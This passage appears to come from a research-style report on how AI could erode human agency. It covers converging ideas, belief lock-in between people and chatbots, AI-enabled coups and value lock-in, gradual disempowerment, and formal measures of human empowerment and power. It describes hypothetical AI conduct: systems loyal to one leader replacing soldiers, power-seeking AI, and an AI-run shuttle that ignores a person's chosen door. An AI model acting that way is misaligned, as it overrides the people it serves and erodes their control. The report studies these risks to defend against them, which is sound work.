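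As with the story writers, individuals benefit. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not.

However, the study compares AI-assisted papers with other papers, and only 0.75% of the papers used AI. The narrower range of that small group does not show that science as a whole became narrower, unless AI drew people away from questions they would otherwise have studied. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their evidence comes from older kinds of machine learning, and their results for generative AI are preliminary.

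AI can also draw scientists towards neglected topics. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied research after the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. Hill and Stein found no sign so far of a similar shift in early drug development.

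The two findings are compatible. If scientists favor topics that have more data, a tool that supplies data about neglected proteins should lead them to study a wider range of proteins. But studying a neglected protein with familiar methods does not necessarily raise a new kind of question, so even this result is better evidence that research has become more varied than that scientists are originating new ideas.

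### When people and models learn from each other

People increasingly get ideas from AI systems, which get many of their own ideas from people. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues propose that this loop can entrench beliefs. A model learns what people think and repeats it to them. They take this as independent support and become more confident. Developers then train the next model on what these more confident people write.

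Their mathematical version has one AI and N − 1 people who try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the height of a hill. Each person keeps taking imperfect measurements. The AI repeatedly combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result, which each person combines with her own measurements. She mistakenly treats the announcement as new evidence, although it already includes her earlier beliefs.

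Write λ₁ for the weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ for the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's stated confidence as much as one's own. Each trip around the loop multiplies the confidence in circulation by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this product is greater than 1, confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh all later evidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the right answer in this case, but does if the product is 1 or less. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

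The threshold is this low only if the AI gives each person a fixed weight, regardless of group size. If it averaged the 100 beliefs, giving each a weight of 1/100, the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, and note that fact-checking, or knowledge the AI gains without learning it from people, could pull a group away from lock-in.

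Next, they simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small language model play 100 people, using opinions from an online debating forum on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy of the model summarised everyone's opinions and presented itself as an expert, and the simulated people updated their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence. The simulation therefore shows how such a loop could produce agreement, but not that real people would respond the same way.

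Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations between ChatGPT and 167,062 users over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in what users typed, focusing on morality, politics and religion. The hypothesis predicts that variety will fall over time, and fall faster when a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

Variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. But on the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes. Among the most active 1% of users, version changes were associated with less variety on all six measures, though only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, because something else might have changed on the same dates. What people type to a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to what they believe, and a fall in variety does not show that the remaining beliefs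 are false or hard to change.

### How values could stay fixed for centuries

Even if everyone in a society agreed today, their grandchildren could disagree. Rulers have tried to make their values permanent, but they died, their officials disobeyed, and new generations grew up with other ideas. Very advanced AI could weaken these sources of change.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the arrival of such systems, discusses several ways this could happen. One is a permanent commitment. For example, a parliament could instruct AI systems to enforce a constitution forever. Unlike human judges, these systems would not have to retire or change how they interpret it.

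A small group could also use AI to seize power and keep it. A dictator today needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI systems loyal to one leader could do their work. Even without a coup, whoever builds the first AI far more capable than people has to decide whom it will obey. Forethought thinks that if that AI soon did nearly all of the economy's work, this decision could settle the balance of power indefinitely.

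Expanding into space might also make a temporary lead permanent. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country that claimed much of this energy first could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them.

All these scenarios depend on AI abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, and they could lock in values that most people at the time approved of. The loop between people and models would make this more dangerous, because a society that had lost its dissenting ideas would have less reason to hesitate before making its values permanent. If AI also came to produce most of a society's culture, as part of a wider displacement of people, fewer dissenting ideas might arise.

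### Proposals for keeping options open

Forethought's proposals mainly aim to delay decisions that would be hard to reverse. To prevent permanent autocracy, governments could require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and armies could buy AI from more than one supplier. Countries could agree not to claim resources in space before negotiating rules for sharing them. They could also slow the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI would speed up its own development, by requiring safety tests for AI used in AI research or keeping people essential to decisions.

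The proposal closest to the agency criterion is to make major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent ones started five years later, and Forethought reports that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. If AI speeds up history, 20 years may be too long, so a law could instead expire after a set amount of computation rather than a set number of years.

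These measures have drawbacks. If a law that protects a minority has an expiry date, a hostile majority can let it lapse. A country that slows down may fear that a rival will not, and putting one country or project safely ahead of the others would create the kind of concentrated power the proposals are meant to prevent. Forethought expects many of its ideas to prove misguided and presents them as starting points for research.

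Expiry dates also do more to protect people's ability to choose than their ability to originate ideas. When a constitution lapses, citizens who can only compare AI-written drafts are in the same position as voters in the twelve-plan referendum. Having people write their own proposals before they consult the AI might help, but it may not be enough. In Jo and Raghavan's story trial, everyone outlined a plot before the chatbot became available, and the AI-assisted stories still came out more alike.

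### Less variety, or less ability?

One argument against these worries is that similar results don't show that people have lost an ability. If 100 towns turn their stations into clinics because they all need a clinic, they have judged well. AI can also make it easier to originate ideas and develop them. The resident who wants to bring back the trains may have had the idea for years without being able to draw up a timetable or estimate the cost. With an AI's help, she could put a serious proposal to the council within days. The less creative writers in Doshi and Hauser's study benefited in a similar way, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that the increases in variety they found may come from people learning to use a versatile tool better.

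To find out whether people are losing the ability to originate ideas, researchers have to test them without AI. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) tested participants 30 days after some of them had used ChatGPT for creative tasks. The users' creativity had returned to the level of people who had never had its help, but their ideas were still more alike. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports two experiments with 1,100 participants. Those who had received guidance from a language model later did worse on their own than those who had not. These results suggest that AI can affect what people produce even after they stop using it. However, they concern brief tasks after limited exposure, and people may recover with practice.

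Longer studies could separate the two explanations, because they predict different results:

| Test | If AI only makes people's output more alike | If people are losing the ability to originate |
|---|---|---|
| Take the AI away for several months | Variety returns | Variety stays low |
| Pay people for originality | Variety largely returns | Payment makes little difference |
| Ask what is missing from an AI's list | People supply good additions | People supply few, or only minor variations |

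A fair version of these tests needs a comparison group that never used AI, and it should examine the most original people as well as the average score. A society can manage with few originators if others take up their ideas. If AI left most people's scores unchanged but discouraged the one person in a thousand who would have founded a new science, the loss would not show in the average.

Tests of individuals also can't show whether a society can still originate new futures, because an idea must be considered when decisions are made. Researchers could follow town councils that use AI and record who first proposed each option, whether it reached a vote, and whether it won. They could compare these councils with others randomly assigned to draft their own options before using the AI. If residents kept proposing things the AI had not listed, but those proposals never reached a vote, the town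 would have lost its ability to originate new futures even though its people could still imagine them.

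## Could humanity lose its influence without any AI seizing power?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity as a whole could lose its influence without any AI seizing power. Companies, governments and audiences would each choose AI over people because it was cheaper or better, until people could no longer steer the economy, state or culture they lived in. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this loss could become permanent even if no AI system seeks power and each does what its operators ask. The loss would affect whole societies, unlike the kind that *Who's in Charge?* examines in individual users' conversations.

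### Six claims

The argument combines descriptions of the world today with predictions about what would follow if it changed:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so. This is an empirical claim.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They act explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and they have implicit influence because the systems need their work and thought. This is also empirical.
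3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want. This is conditional.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. This joins an empirical claim about existing incentives to a conditional one about AI.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make failures in the others worse. The connections are an empirical matter, but the claim that they will spread failure is a prediction.
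6. If the systems go wrong together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. This is conditional, and Kulveit and colleagues add the value judgment that it would be an existential catastrophe.

None of the six claims is that AI will replace people. The conditional claims matter only if machines come to outcompete people at nearly everything, including decision-making and companionship. Someone who rejects that forecast can accept all six claims without worrying.

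The central mechanism is implicit influence, which people have because institutions need them. A factory owner who cares nothing for his workers still needs them fed, rested and able to read the safety manual. A king who wants a bigger army needs healthy subjects. Even an ideology cannot last if it leads all its followers to starve. Institutions have therefore had some reason to look after people even when nobody made them do so. Because institutions have always needed people, it is hard to know how much of their good behaviour depends on that need.

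Some critics think the argument is too optimistic about the present. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that everything after the opening claim depends on how well today's systems serve people. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asks when humans were ever in control. But implicit influence requires only that institutions do worse when people are starving or absent, which can be true of a market that nobody directs.

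The historical evidence for this mechanism is mixed. A commenter on a critical post about the hypothesis points out that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large part of their populations. Important exceptions are the Soviet famine of the 1930s and the Chinese famine of around 1960, which killed millions of people whose labour the state needed. Being needed gives people some protection, but rulers can still ignore or misjudge that need.

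### A state that stops living off wages

Suppose a country taxes wages at 40% and profits at 20%. Its output is 100, of which workers receive 60, matching the labour share of about 60% in Kulveit and colleagues' baseline figures. Over twenty years, AI takes over most jobs, output triples, and wages fall to a tenth of output.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
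| Profits | 40 | 270 |
| Tax from wages | 24 | 12 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 54 |
| Total tax | 32 | 66 |
| Wage taxes as a share of total tax | 75% | 18% |

The government is richer, although its revenue has fallen from 32% of output to 22%. In a model of the European Union in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automation also raises tax receipts through growth, but they grow more slowly than output because income moves from labour to more lightly taxed capital.

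The change also reduces workers' leverage over the government. Before automation, the machines stand idle without workers, so a month-long general strike costs the treasury a month's revenue, or about 8% of the annual total. Afterwards the machines keep running, and the same strike costs only a month of wage taxes, about 1.5% of annual revenue.

Replacing workers with machines would also change ministers' ordinary decisions. A school now recovers part of its cost because its pupils grow up to earn taxable wages. Without those wages, it would be purely an expense, while a new power line for a data centre would raise revenue within a year. A minister who cares about children might still build the school, but she would have to defend it against colleagues whose projects raise more revenue. If machines also replaced soldiers and police officers, the government would no longer need citizens' cooperation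 to enforce its decisions.

Citizens of this country can still vote, but they have lost most of their implicit influence. They now depend on explicit influence such as voting, just when the government has less to lose by ignoring them.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a country to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and so has less reason to look after its people. Resource income doesn't always have this effect. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas, and has a stable democracy and generous public services. But Norwegians built their democratic institutions before they found the oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax. Norway is therefore evidence that institutions can survive a large resource income, but not that they would survive if hardly anyone's work were needed.

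The same paper urges governments to pass a token tax, a levy on the use of AI, before they lose the incentive to do so. This may not be enough, because in the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), AI services eventually make up so little of total output that taxing them becomes irrelevant, and capital ownership alone determines who is rich. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds that much of the income may go to owners abroad. This is a particular problem for countries such as the United Kingdom, which the paper treats as an importer of AI.

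*Redistributive Policies* compares two remedies that can give people identical incomes. A government can give everyone a share of the capital, or it can leave ownership alone and tax capital to pay everyone a basic income. The basic income keeps pace with capital income only if the government keeps raising it, and capital owners would have a reason to lobby against that. Two people with the same income could therefore have very different amounts of influence if one owns shares and the other depends on next year's budget.

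### Losing influence while growing richer

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth, but their share of influence over the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs, although the economy around them may be very rich.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States' gross domestic product (GDP), so American companies have to pay attention to what people want. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 10,000 while people's spending grows from 70 to 700. People can buy ten times as much as before, and a survey of living standards would show a huge boom. But their spending has fallen from 70% of the economy to 7%, and companies now earn most of their money by supplying AI developers and other automated businesses.

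A small share of the economy is not always harmful. Switzerland produces less than 1% of the world's output, but the Swiss still run their own affairs. A falling share becomes a problem when the rest of the economy competes for things that people need and cannot easily make more of. If people's incomes rise tenfold but demand from data centres raises the price of land twentyfold, people can afford only half as much land as before. If the same happens to energy and farmland, relative disempowerment can become absolute.

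Relative loss can also be political. The residents of the well-kept country, for example, live comfortably but have no influence over the national budget.

### Somebody would own the machines

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, by Tom Davidson, is the most detailed criticism. He agrees that people will stop earning wages if AI does all the work, but argues that all income will then come from capital, which people own. They could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition would push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems, because anyone could make more copies. Governments could also tax the wages.

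On this reasoning, a few owners would become extremely powerful, but humanity as a whole would keep its influence. Davidson calls this concentration of power a serious risk. He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies could lose power to their own machines if those machines were honest and obedient. He grants that there are coherent scenarios in which every human is disempowered even after technical alignment is solved. But he guesses that these are ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

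That estimate comes from notes he describes as very rough, and it covers only the case where alignment is solved and nobody keeps power. The estimate matters less for the agency criterion than it may seem to. If fifty people owned everything, humanity would keep its influence in Bales's sense, since human choices would still steer civilisation, but nearly everybody else would have lost their influence through the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe.

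Several of the paper's authors replied in the comments on Davidson's post that income from capital is less secure than income from work, because property rights exist only as long as a state enforces them. Davidson asked why this would be a greater problem than it is today. The reply was that a worker who loses her savings can go on earning, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

They also pointed out that most Americans and Canadians could not legally buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another commenter replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so the rules help explain why some people get richer than others but not why machines would get richer than people. That seems right, and it supports Davidson's forecast of concentrated human power.

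The replies are stronger on whether owning something means controlling it. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from medieval officials who collected money for the king to spend. The agency's name still refers to the king, but he has little say over the revenue. Similarly, people could legally own companies run entirely by AI but have no practical say in what those companies did.

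A critic objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II fled after trying to govern against Parliament. Later kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to those two and to Louis XVI. On this reading, the history resembles a violent takeover followed by peaceful surrenders. The critic also acknowledged that writers such as Voltaire persuaded some aristocrats to share power, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues expect from AI that produces most of a society's culture. The British monarchy shows that formal and real power can separate, but it is poor evidence that this happens without conflict.

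Davidson expects culture to keep serving wealthy consumers' interests, because they will pay for films and ideas that are good for them. People who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who flourished. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what consumers want. He notes that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan already influence political debate in the United States, although the people behind them have very little money.

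### Won't another system step in?

Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* describes a pattern in how people respond to the hypothesis. They answer the concern that people may lose their economic power by saying that the state will redistribute wealth. When told that the state may lose its reasons to do so, they say that democratic culture will hold it to account. When told that AI may come to shape culture, they look to the market or to new laws. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three threats arise because the system no longer needs people.

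A shared cause makes it much more likely that several safeguards will fail together. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 20% chance of failing to protect people's influence. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If a shared cause means they always fail together, the chance is 20%. The real degree of dependence is presumably somewhere between these extremes, but nobody has measured it.

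Davidson replies, persuasively, that connections between systems can also spread success. People start out with money, votes and a culture that favours them, and they could use each to defend the others. Rich citizens can fund campaigns for the right to vote, and voters can demand a share in the capital. Kulveit and colleagues show that decline could reinforce itself, but not that it would spread faster than people's attempts to repair it.

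AI that was both capable and loyal to people would make problems much easier to fix. Davidson suggests that society could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, so a slightly misaligned AI might not stay that way for long. Kulveit replies that citizens probably won't have superintelligent representatives of their own, because companies and governments will have built the most capable systems, and by then weaker AI will have changed those institutions' goals. Even a perfectly obedient system could keep serving a ministry that no longer served the public. Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be good, but that is a separate question from whether people would lose influence by doing so.

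### Time to respond

Davidson is also reassured that the loss of influence would be gradual. People could watch it happen, understand it better each year, and use AI to help them respond, whereas they may discover a coup too late to stop it. He therefore thinks much of this work can wait. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years. In that case, a parliament that takes four years to agree on a new tax would have time for only one attempt.

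People may also fail to stop a problem they see clearly. Suppose the governments of two rival countries decide each year whether to automate their ministries and armies or keep people in charge, which is slower. If both keep people in charge, each gets a benefit of 8. If only one automates, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both automate, each gets 4. In any single year, each government does better by automating, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 4 when they could have had 8.

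Davidson replies that the same rivals would face this choice again and again, which makes cooperation possible. Each government can promise to keep people in charge until the other automates, and then to automate for good. Write δ for the value a government places on a benefit next year, compared with the same benefit now. Keeping the promise forever is worth 8/(1 − δ). Breaking it gains 10 this year and 4 every year afterwards, which is worth 10 + 4δ/(1 − δ). The agreement therefore holds if

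δ ≥ 1/3.

Most governments probably care that much about next year. But if it takes three years to discover that a rival has cheated, the cheater collects 10 each year, and δ has to be at least 0.69. If a short lead lets the cheater stay ahead for good, no value of δ is high enough.

Verification is therefore crucial, and Davidson himself explains why it could fail. To check that a rival's AI will keep an agreement, one country's AI would have to inspect the other's training data and code. The rival would refuse because it couldn't know that the inspector wouldn't pass on its secrets. One of the paper's authors adds that the parties may agree that cooperation would benefit everyone and still quarrel over how to divide the gains. He also argues that some leaders may accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a century and leaves everything to their AI afterwards, which puts pressure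 on their rivals to do the same.

Davidson made the best case he could for the hypothesis, imagining about twenty competing AI developers, products that flatter their users, and ideologies that justify handing over control. He found the case more convincing than he had expected, but he still doesn't consider losing influence this way a major risk.

### Would people go quietly?

A different criticism is that the hypothesis treats people as far too passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that worsens the decline and leave out feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on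 strike for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers.

Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, and the United States regulates AI lightly. A global and permanent loss of influence would have to happen in all of them despite these differences. He uses "social singularity" for a break in which people's expectations of very advanced AI change politics enough to redirect AI development, possibly before the technology exists.

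Jedlička is right that a forecast should include resistance, but his own examples leave open whether it would succeed. The Luddites did not stop the power loom. He accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often brief, and adds that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Strikes also depend on the influence that the hypothesis expects people to lose, as the example of the country living off profits shows. Hollywood's writers could bargain because studios still needed their scripts. To succeed, resistance will probably have to come while people's work is still needed.

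Divergence between countries helps only if a country that keeps people in charge can stay independent of faster rivals. Jedlička does not claim to predict which path events will take, and he grants that they could follow the gradual path for a long time before an uprising interrupted it.

### Signs of displacement

One possible indicator is the share of an AI company's own research that its AI systems lead. If that share rose steeply within months, the short timescale that Mowshowitz describes would be more believable, although a company rating itself might overstate its systems' role. It would still be unclear whether the staff had lost influence over the research, because they might supervise it like Carla, the loan officer who read every file, or like Anna, who signed them all unread.

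Surveys of firms can show how widely AI has spread, but they may count a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has replaced its managers with AI. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone, and we cannot tell from a rising adoption rate which stage workers have reached.

Employment studies bear more directly on whether the economy still needs people. Suppose a study found that employment was falling among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. If AI was the cause, employers would be starting to need fewer beginners, which would later leave fewer experienced staff who could check AI's work. Even that wouldn't show that people had lost their influence, because graduates who can't find programming jobs may find other work, and they can still vote.

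Researchers could test the mechanism more directly by tracking labour's share of national income and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. In the invented country, the first fell from 60% to 10% and the second from 75% to 18%. If both fell steeply in some real countries and not in others, researchers could compare how closely each government's policies followed public opinion before and after. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that governments would become less responsive where the fall was steepest. If they remained just as responsive for many years, that would be evidence that votes can protect people's influence even when the state no longer depends on their work.

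## Can human agency be measured?

Labour's share of income is at best an indirect sign of how much influence people have. Some researchers have tried to define a direct measure that anyone with a good enough model of a situation could calculate for the people in it. A regulator could use such a measure to compare two designs for the same system, or to check whether a system's users were losing influence from year to year.

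### Four doors

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv look for a quantity useful to any creature. They suggest that sugar is valuable to a bacterium, status to a chimpanzee and money to a person because each brings more options. They call the quantity empowerment and define it as the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what the agent later senses.

The definition treats an action A as a message that the agent sends, and the later situation S as the message that arrives. The information S carries about A is

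I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is the uncertainty about S, in bits, when the action A is unknown, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains when A is known. The difference between them depends on how often the agent takes each action, and empowerment is the largest difference that any set of action frequencies would give.

Suppose a woman must leave a hall through one of four doors, each leading to a different room. If she uses each door equally often, someone who does not know her choice faces four equally likely rooms, so H(S) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Someone who knows the door also knows the room, so H(S | A) = 0 and her empowerment is 2 bits. If somebody locks two of the doors, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general rule that perfect control over N distinguishable situations is worth log₂ N bits.

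Now the doors are unlocked, but each one opens onto a shuttle that an AI controls. The AI picks a room at random, whichever door she used. She is equally likely to end up in any of the four rooms, so H(S) is 2 bits again. But knowing her door no longer helps anyone predict the room, so H(S | A) is also 2 bits and her empowerment is 0.

If the AI follows her choice half the time and otherwise picks a room at random, she reaches the room she chose 62.5% of the time. Her empowerment is then about 0.45 bits, less than a quarter of what it was with four working doors.

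| Situation | Rooms she may end up in | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Four working doors | 4 | 2 bits |
| Two doors locked | 2 | 1 bit |
| AI respects her choice half the time | 4 | 0.45 bits |
| AI picks a room at random | 4 | 0 bits |
| AI always picks the kitchen | 1 | 0 bits |

Like causal relevance, empowerment depends on what a person could do. A woman with four working doors, each leading to a different room, has 2 bits of empowerment even if she goes to the kitchen every day. She would have to choose doors at random to send the full 2 bits, but *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) distinguishes this information-maximising behaviour from how an agent actually acts.

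The maximum is hard to calculate in complicated environments. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses "effective" empowerment, the information that a person's actual pattern of behaviour carries. By this measure, the woman who always goes to the kitchen has 0 bits, while someone who chooses doors by rolling a die has nearly 2. A low score may therefore reflect a settled habit rather than a loss of influence.

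Klyubin and colleagues also count only effects that reach the agent's own senses. A vote that changes the world after the voter's death would add nothing to her empowerment, but an experience machine that responded to its user's actions could give her as many bits of empowerment as real life. Many later versions avoid this by measuring effects on the state of the world.

### Rooms that stay within reach

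Two well-known safety measures were designed for a different problem, the damage an AI might do to its surroundings while pursuing a task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) develops one of them, relative reachability, which penalises an AI for making situations harder to reach than they would have been under some baseline, such as the AI doing nothing. A situation's reachability is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps in the best route to it and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a room one step away scores 0.9, a room two steps away scores 0.81, and a room that can't be reached scores 0.

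Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), uses objectives in place of situations. The designer gives the AI some extra objectives besides its main task. Write Qᵢ(a) for the best score the AI could expect on extra objective i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(a₀) for the score it could expect after a baseline action. Apart from a scaling factor, the AI pays a penalty of

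λ × (|Q₁(a) − Q₁(a₀)| + … + |Q_N(a) − Q_N(a₀)|),

where a larger λ makes it more cautious. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the method produces careful but effective behaviour even when the extra objectives are random. The penalty treats gains and losses alike, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that this helps to avoid giving the AI a reason to manipulate or protect particular abilities.

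Either penalty could discourage an AI from bricking up two of the four doors, but neither would reliably discourage it from ignoring the woman's choice. The shuttle can take her to any room in one step, so every room stays as reachable as before. Attainable utility preservation might penalise the AI for taking over the shuttle, because that increases what the AI can achieve. But once the AI runs the shuttle, it can pursue its extra objectives just as well tomorrow whether it obeys or ignores her today.

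Yang and colleagues make this criticism of both methods, which they say ignore whether a person's own actions bring about a situation. They propose measuring a person's loss as her empowerment with a reference assistant minus her empowerment with the real one. If the woman used all four doors equally often, replacing an obedient shuttle with a random one would reduce her empowerment by 2 bits.

### Influence over things nobody wants

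A person can have high empowerment and still be unable to get anything she wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this. In one of its examples, a person has four possible goals and a board with seven switches. At each of three steps she can flip one switch or leave the board alone, which gives her 8 options per step and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories. Her empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits, but the AI has blocked all four goals and the switches do nothing she cares about.

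Under a different policy, the AI freezes the switches and lets her reach any goal she chooses. Only 13 histories are possible, because she can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or reach none. Her empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. This is less than the useless board gives her, so an AI that maximised empowerment would choose the board. Adding switches or steps can widen the gap without limit.

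*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) tries to solve this by including goals in the measure. Inspired by Sen's capability approach, it considers what a person would be able to achieve. The AI needs a list of goals she might have and a model of how she would behave if she pursued each one, but it does not have to know what she wants. Each goal is a set of situations in which she would count it as achieved.

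Her capability to attain a goal g, written C(g), is

- 1 if g already holds,
- 0 if everything has ended and g does not hold,
- otherwise γ times the average value of C(g) at the next step.

The discount γ is again slightly below 1, so goals she can reach sooner count for more. Without the discount, C(g) is simply the probability that she would attain g if she tried. Her individual power combines her capabilities for all k goals on the list:

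I = log₂(C(g₁)² + … + C(g_k)²).

Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, a person who can attain either of two goals for certain has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. If she instead has a probability of one half for each of four goals, she has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. This would happen if she could only choose which of two coins to toss, one sending her to the kitchen or the library and the other to the garden or the workshop. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because even with the coins she controls which pair of rooms she might end up in. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the coins a lower score because she cannot rely on getting what she wants.

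With four working doors her individual power is 2 bits, and with two locked it is 1 bit, the same as her empowerment. If the AI picks a room at random, each capability is ¼ and her power is log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits. If the AI always picks the kitchen, her power is 0, because one goal is certain and the others are impossible. Power can be negative here because the examples count only goals about where she ends up. In the full model, the list of goals always includes one that describes the present situation, so nobody's power falls below 0.

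### Adding up people

To combine several people's power into one number, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ)),

where I₁ to Iₙ are the individual powers and ξ sets how much inequality matters. With ξ = 1, two people who have 2 bits each give P = −log₂(¼ + ¼) = 1. If one has 3 bits and the other 1, P falls to 0.68. If one has 4 bits and the other none, P is −0.09, although the total is still 4 bits.

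The formula protects a person's last bit, but only up to a point. If two people have 1 bit each, P = 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, P stays below 0 however powerful the other becomes. But large enough gains for two other people could outweigh the loss. In general, if everyone starts with 1 bit, gains to k others cannot make up for the loss of one person's last bit as long as k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person's last bit against the gains of eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33, and P would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful people alive.

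The formula's treatment of births and deaths is stranger, although Heitzig and Potham do not work it out. When a third person with 2 bits joins two others who have 2 bits each, P falls from 1 to 0.42, even though nobody has lost anything. A newcomer with 10 bits also lowers it slightly. If one of the original pair dies and is no longer counted, P rises from 1 to 2. The rise is larger when the person who dies is powerless. A pair with 2 bits and 0 bits has P = −0.32, which rises to 2 when the person with 0 bits dies.

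This happens because Heitzig and Potham require that adding an all-powerful person leave P unchanged, so that the measure focuses on people who lack power. Since more individual power always raises P, adding anyone with less than unlimited power must lower it.

Keeping the dead on the list with 0 bits would make a death count as a loss. It would not help with births, because people who do not exist yet are not on the list. If the list included possible future people at 0 bits, every birth would count as a gain, and an AI might value creating people more than helping those already alive. Averaging over the living would avoid the penalty for an ordinary birth, but the average would still rise when a powerless person died. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that problems of population ethics and the question of who counts as human are likely to arise.

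Another difficulty is that P combines only individual powers. When the 10,001 people vote on whether to close a road, a voter gets the result she wants about 50.4% of the time if each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. Her power over the road is therefore log₂(2 × 0.504²), or −0.98 bits. If the town replaced the vote with a coin toss, her power would be −1 bit. With ξ = 1, P would also fall by only 0.02 bits, although the town would have lost all its influence over the road.

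Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of also calculating the power of groups, which would register the loss. Acting together, the voters can guarantee that the road closes or that it stays open, so they have 1 bit of power, which the coin toss would reduce to −1. But a town of 10,001 people contains an astronomical number of possible groups, and somebody would have to decide which ones to count.

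### Which parts the axioms force

Heitzig and Potham derive their formulas from axioms, conditions that they think a measure of power should meet. The axioms settle some features completely and leave others open:

| Feature | Main conditions behind it | What remains a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Capability rests on an average over what may happen next | It depends only on the probabilities of what happens, and the same rule applies at every step | Using a plain probability with a fixed discount |
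| Individual power adds up powers of C(g) | The names of goals do not matter, unreachable goals add nothing, reliability is better, and delaying every goal equally does not change rankings | Squaring C(g), as opposed to using another exponent above 1 |
| A logarithm of that sum | Power over two independent matters adds up | The unit |
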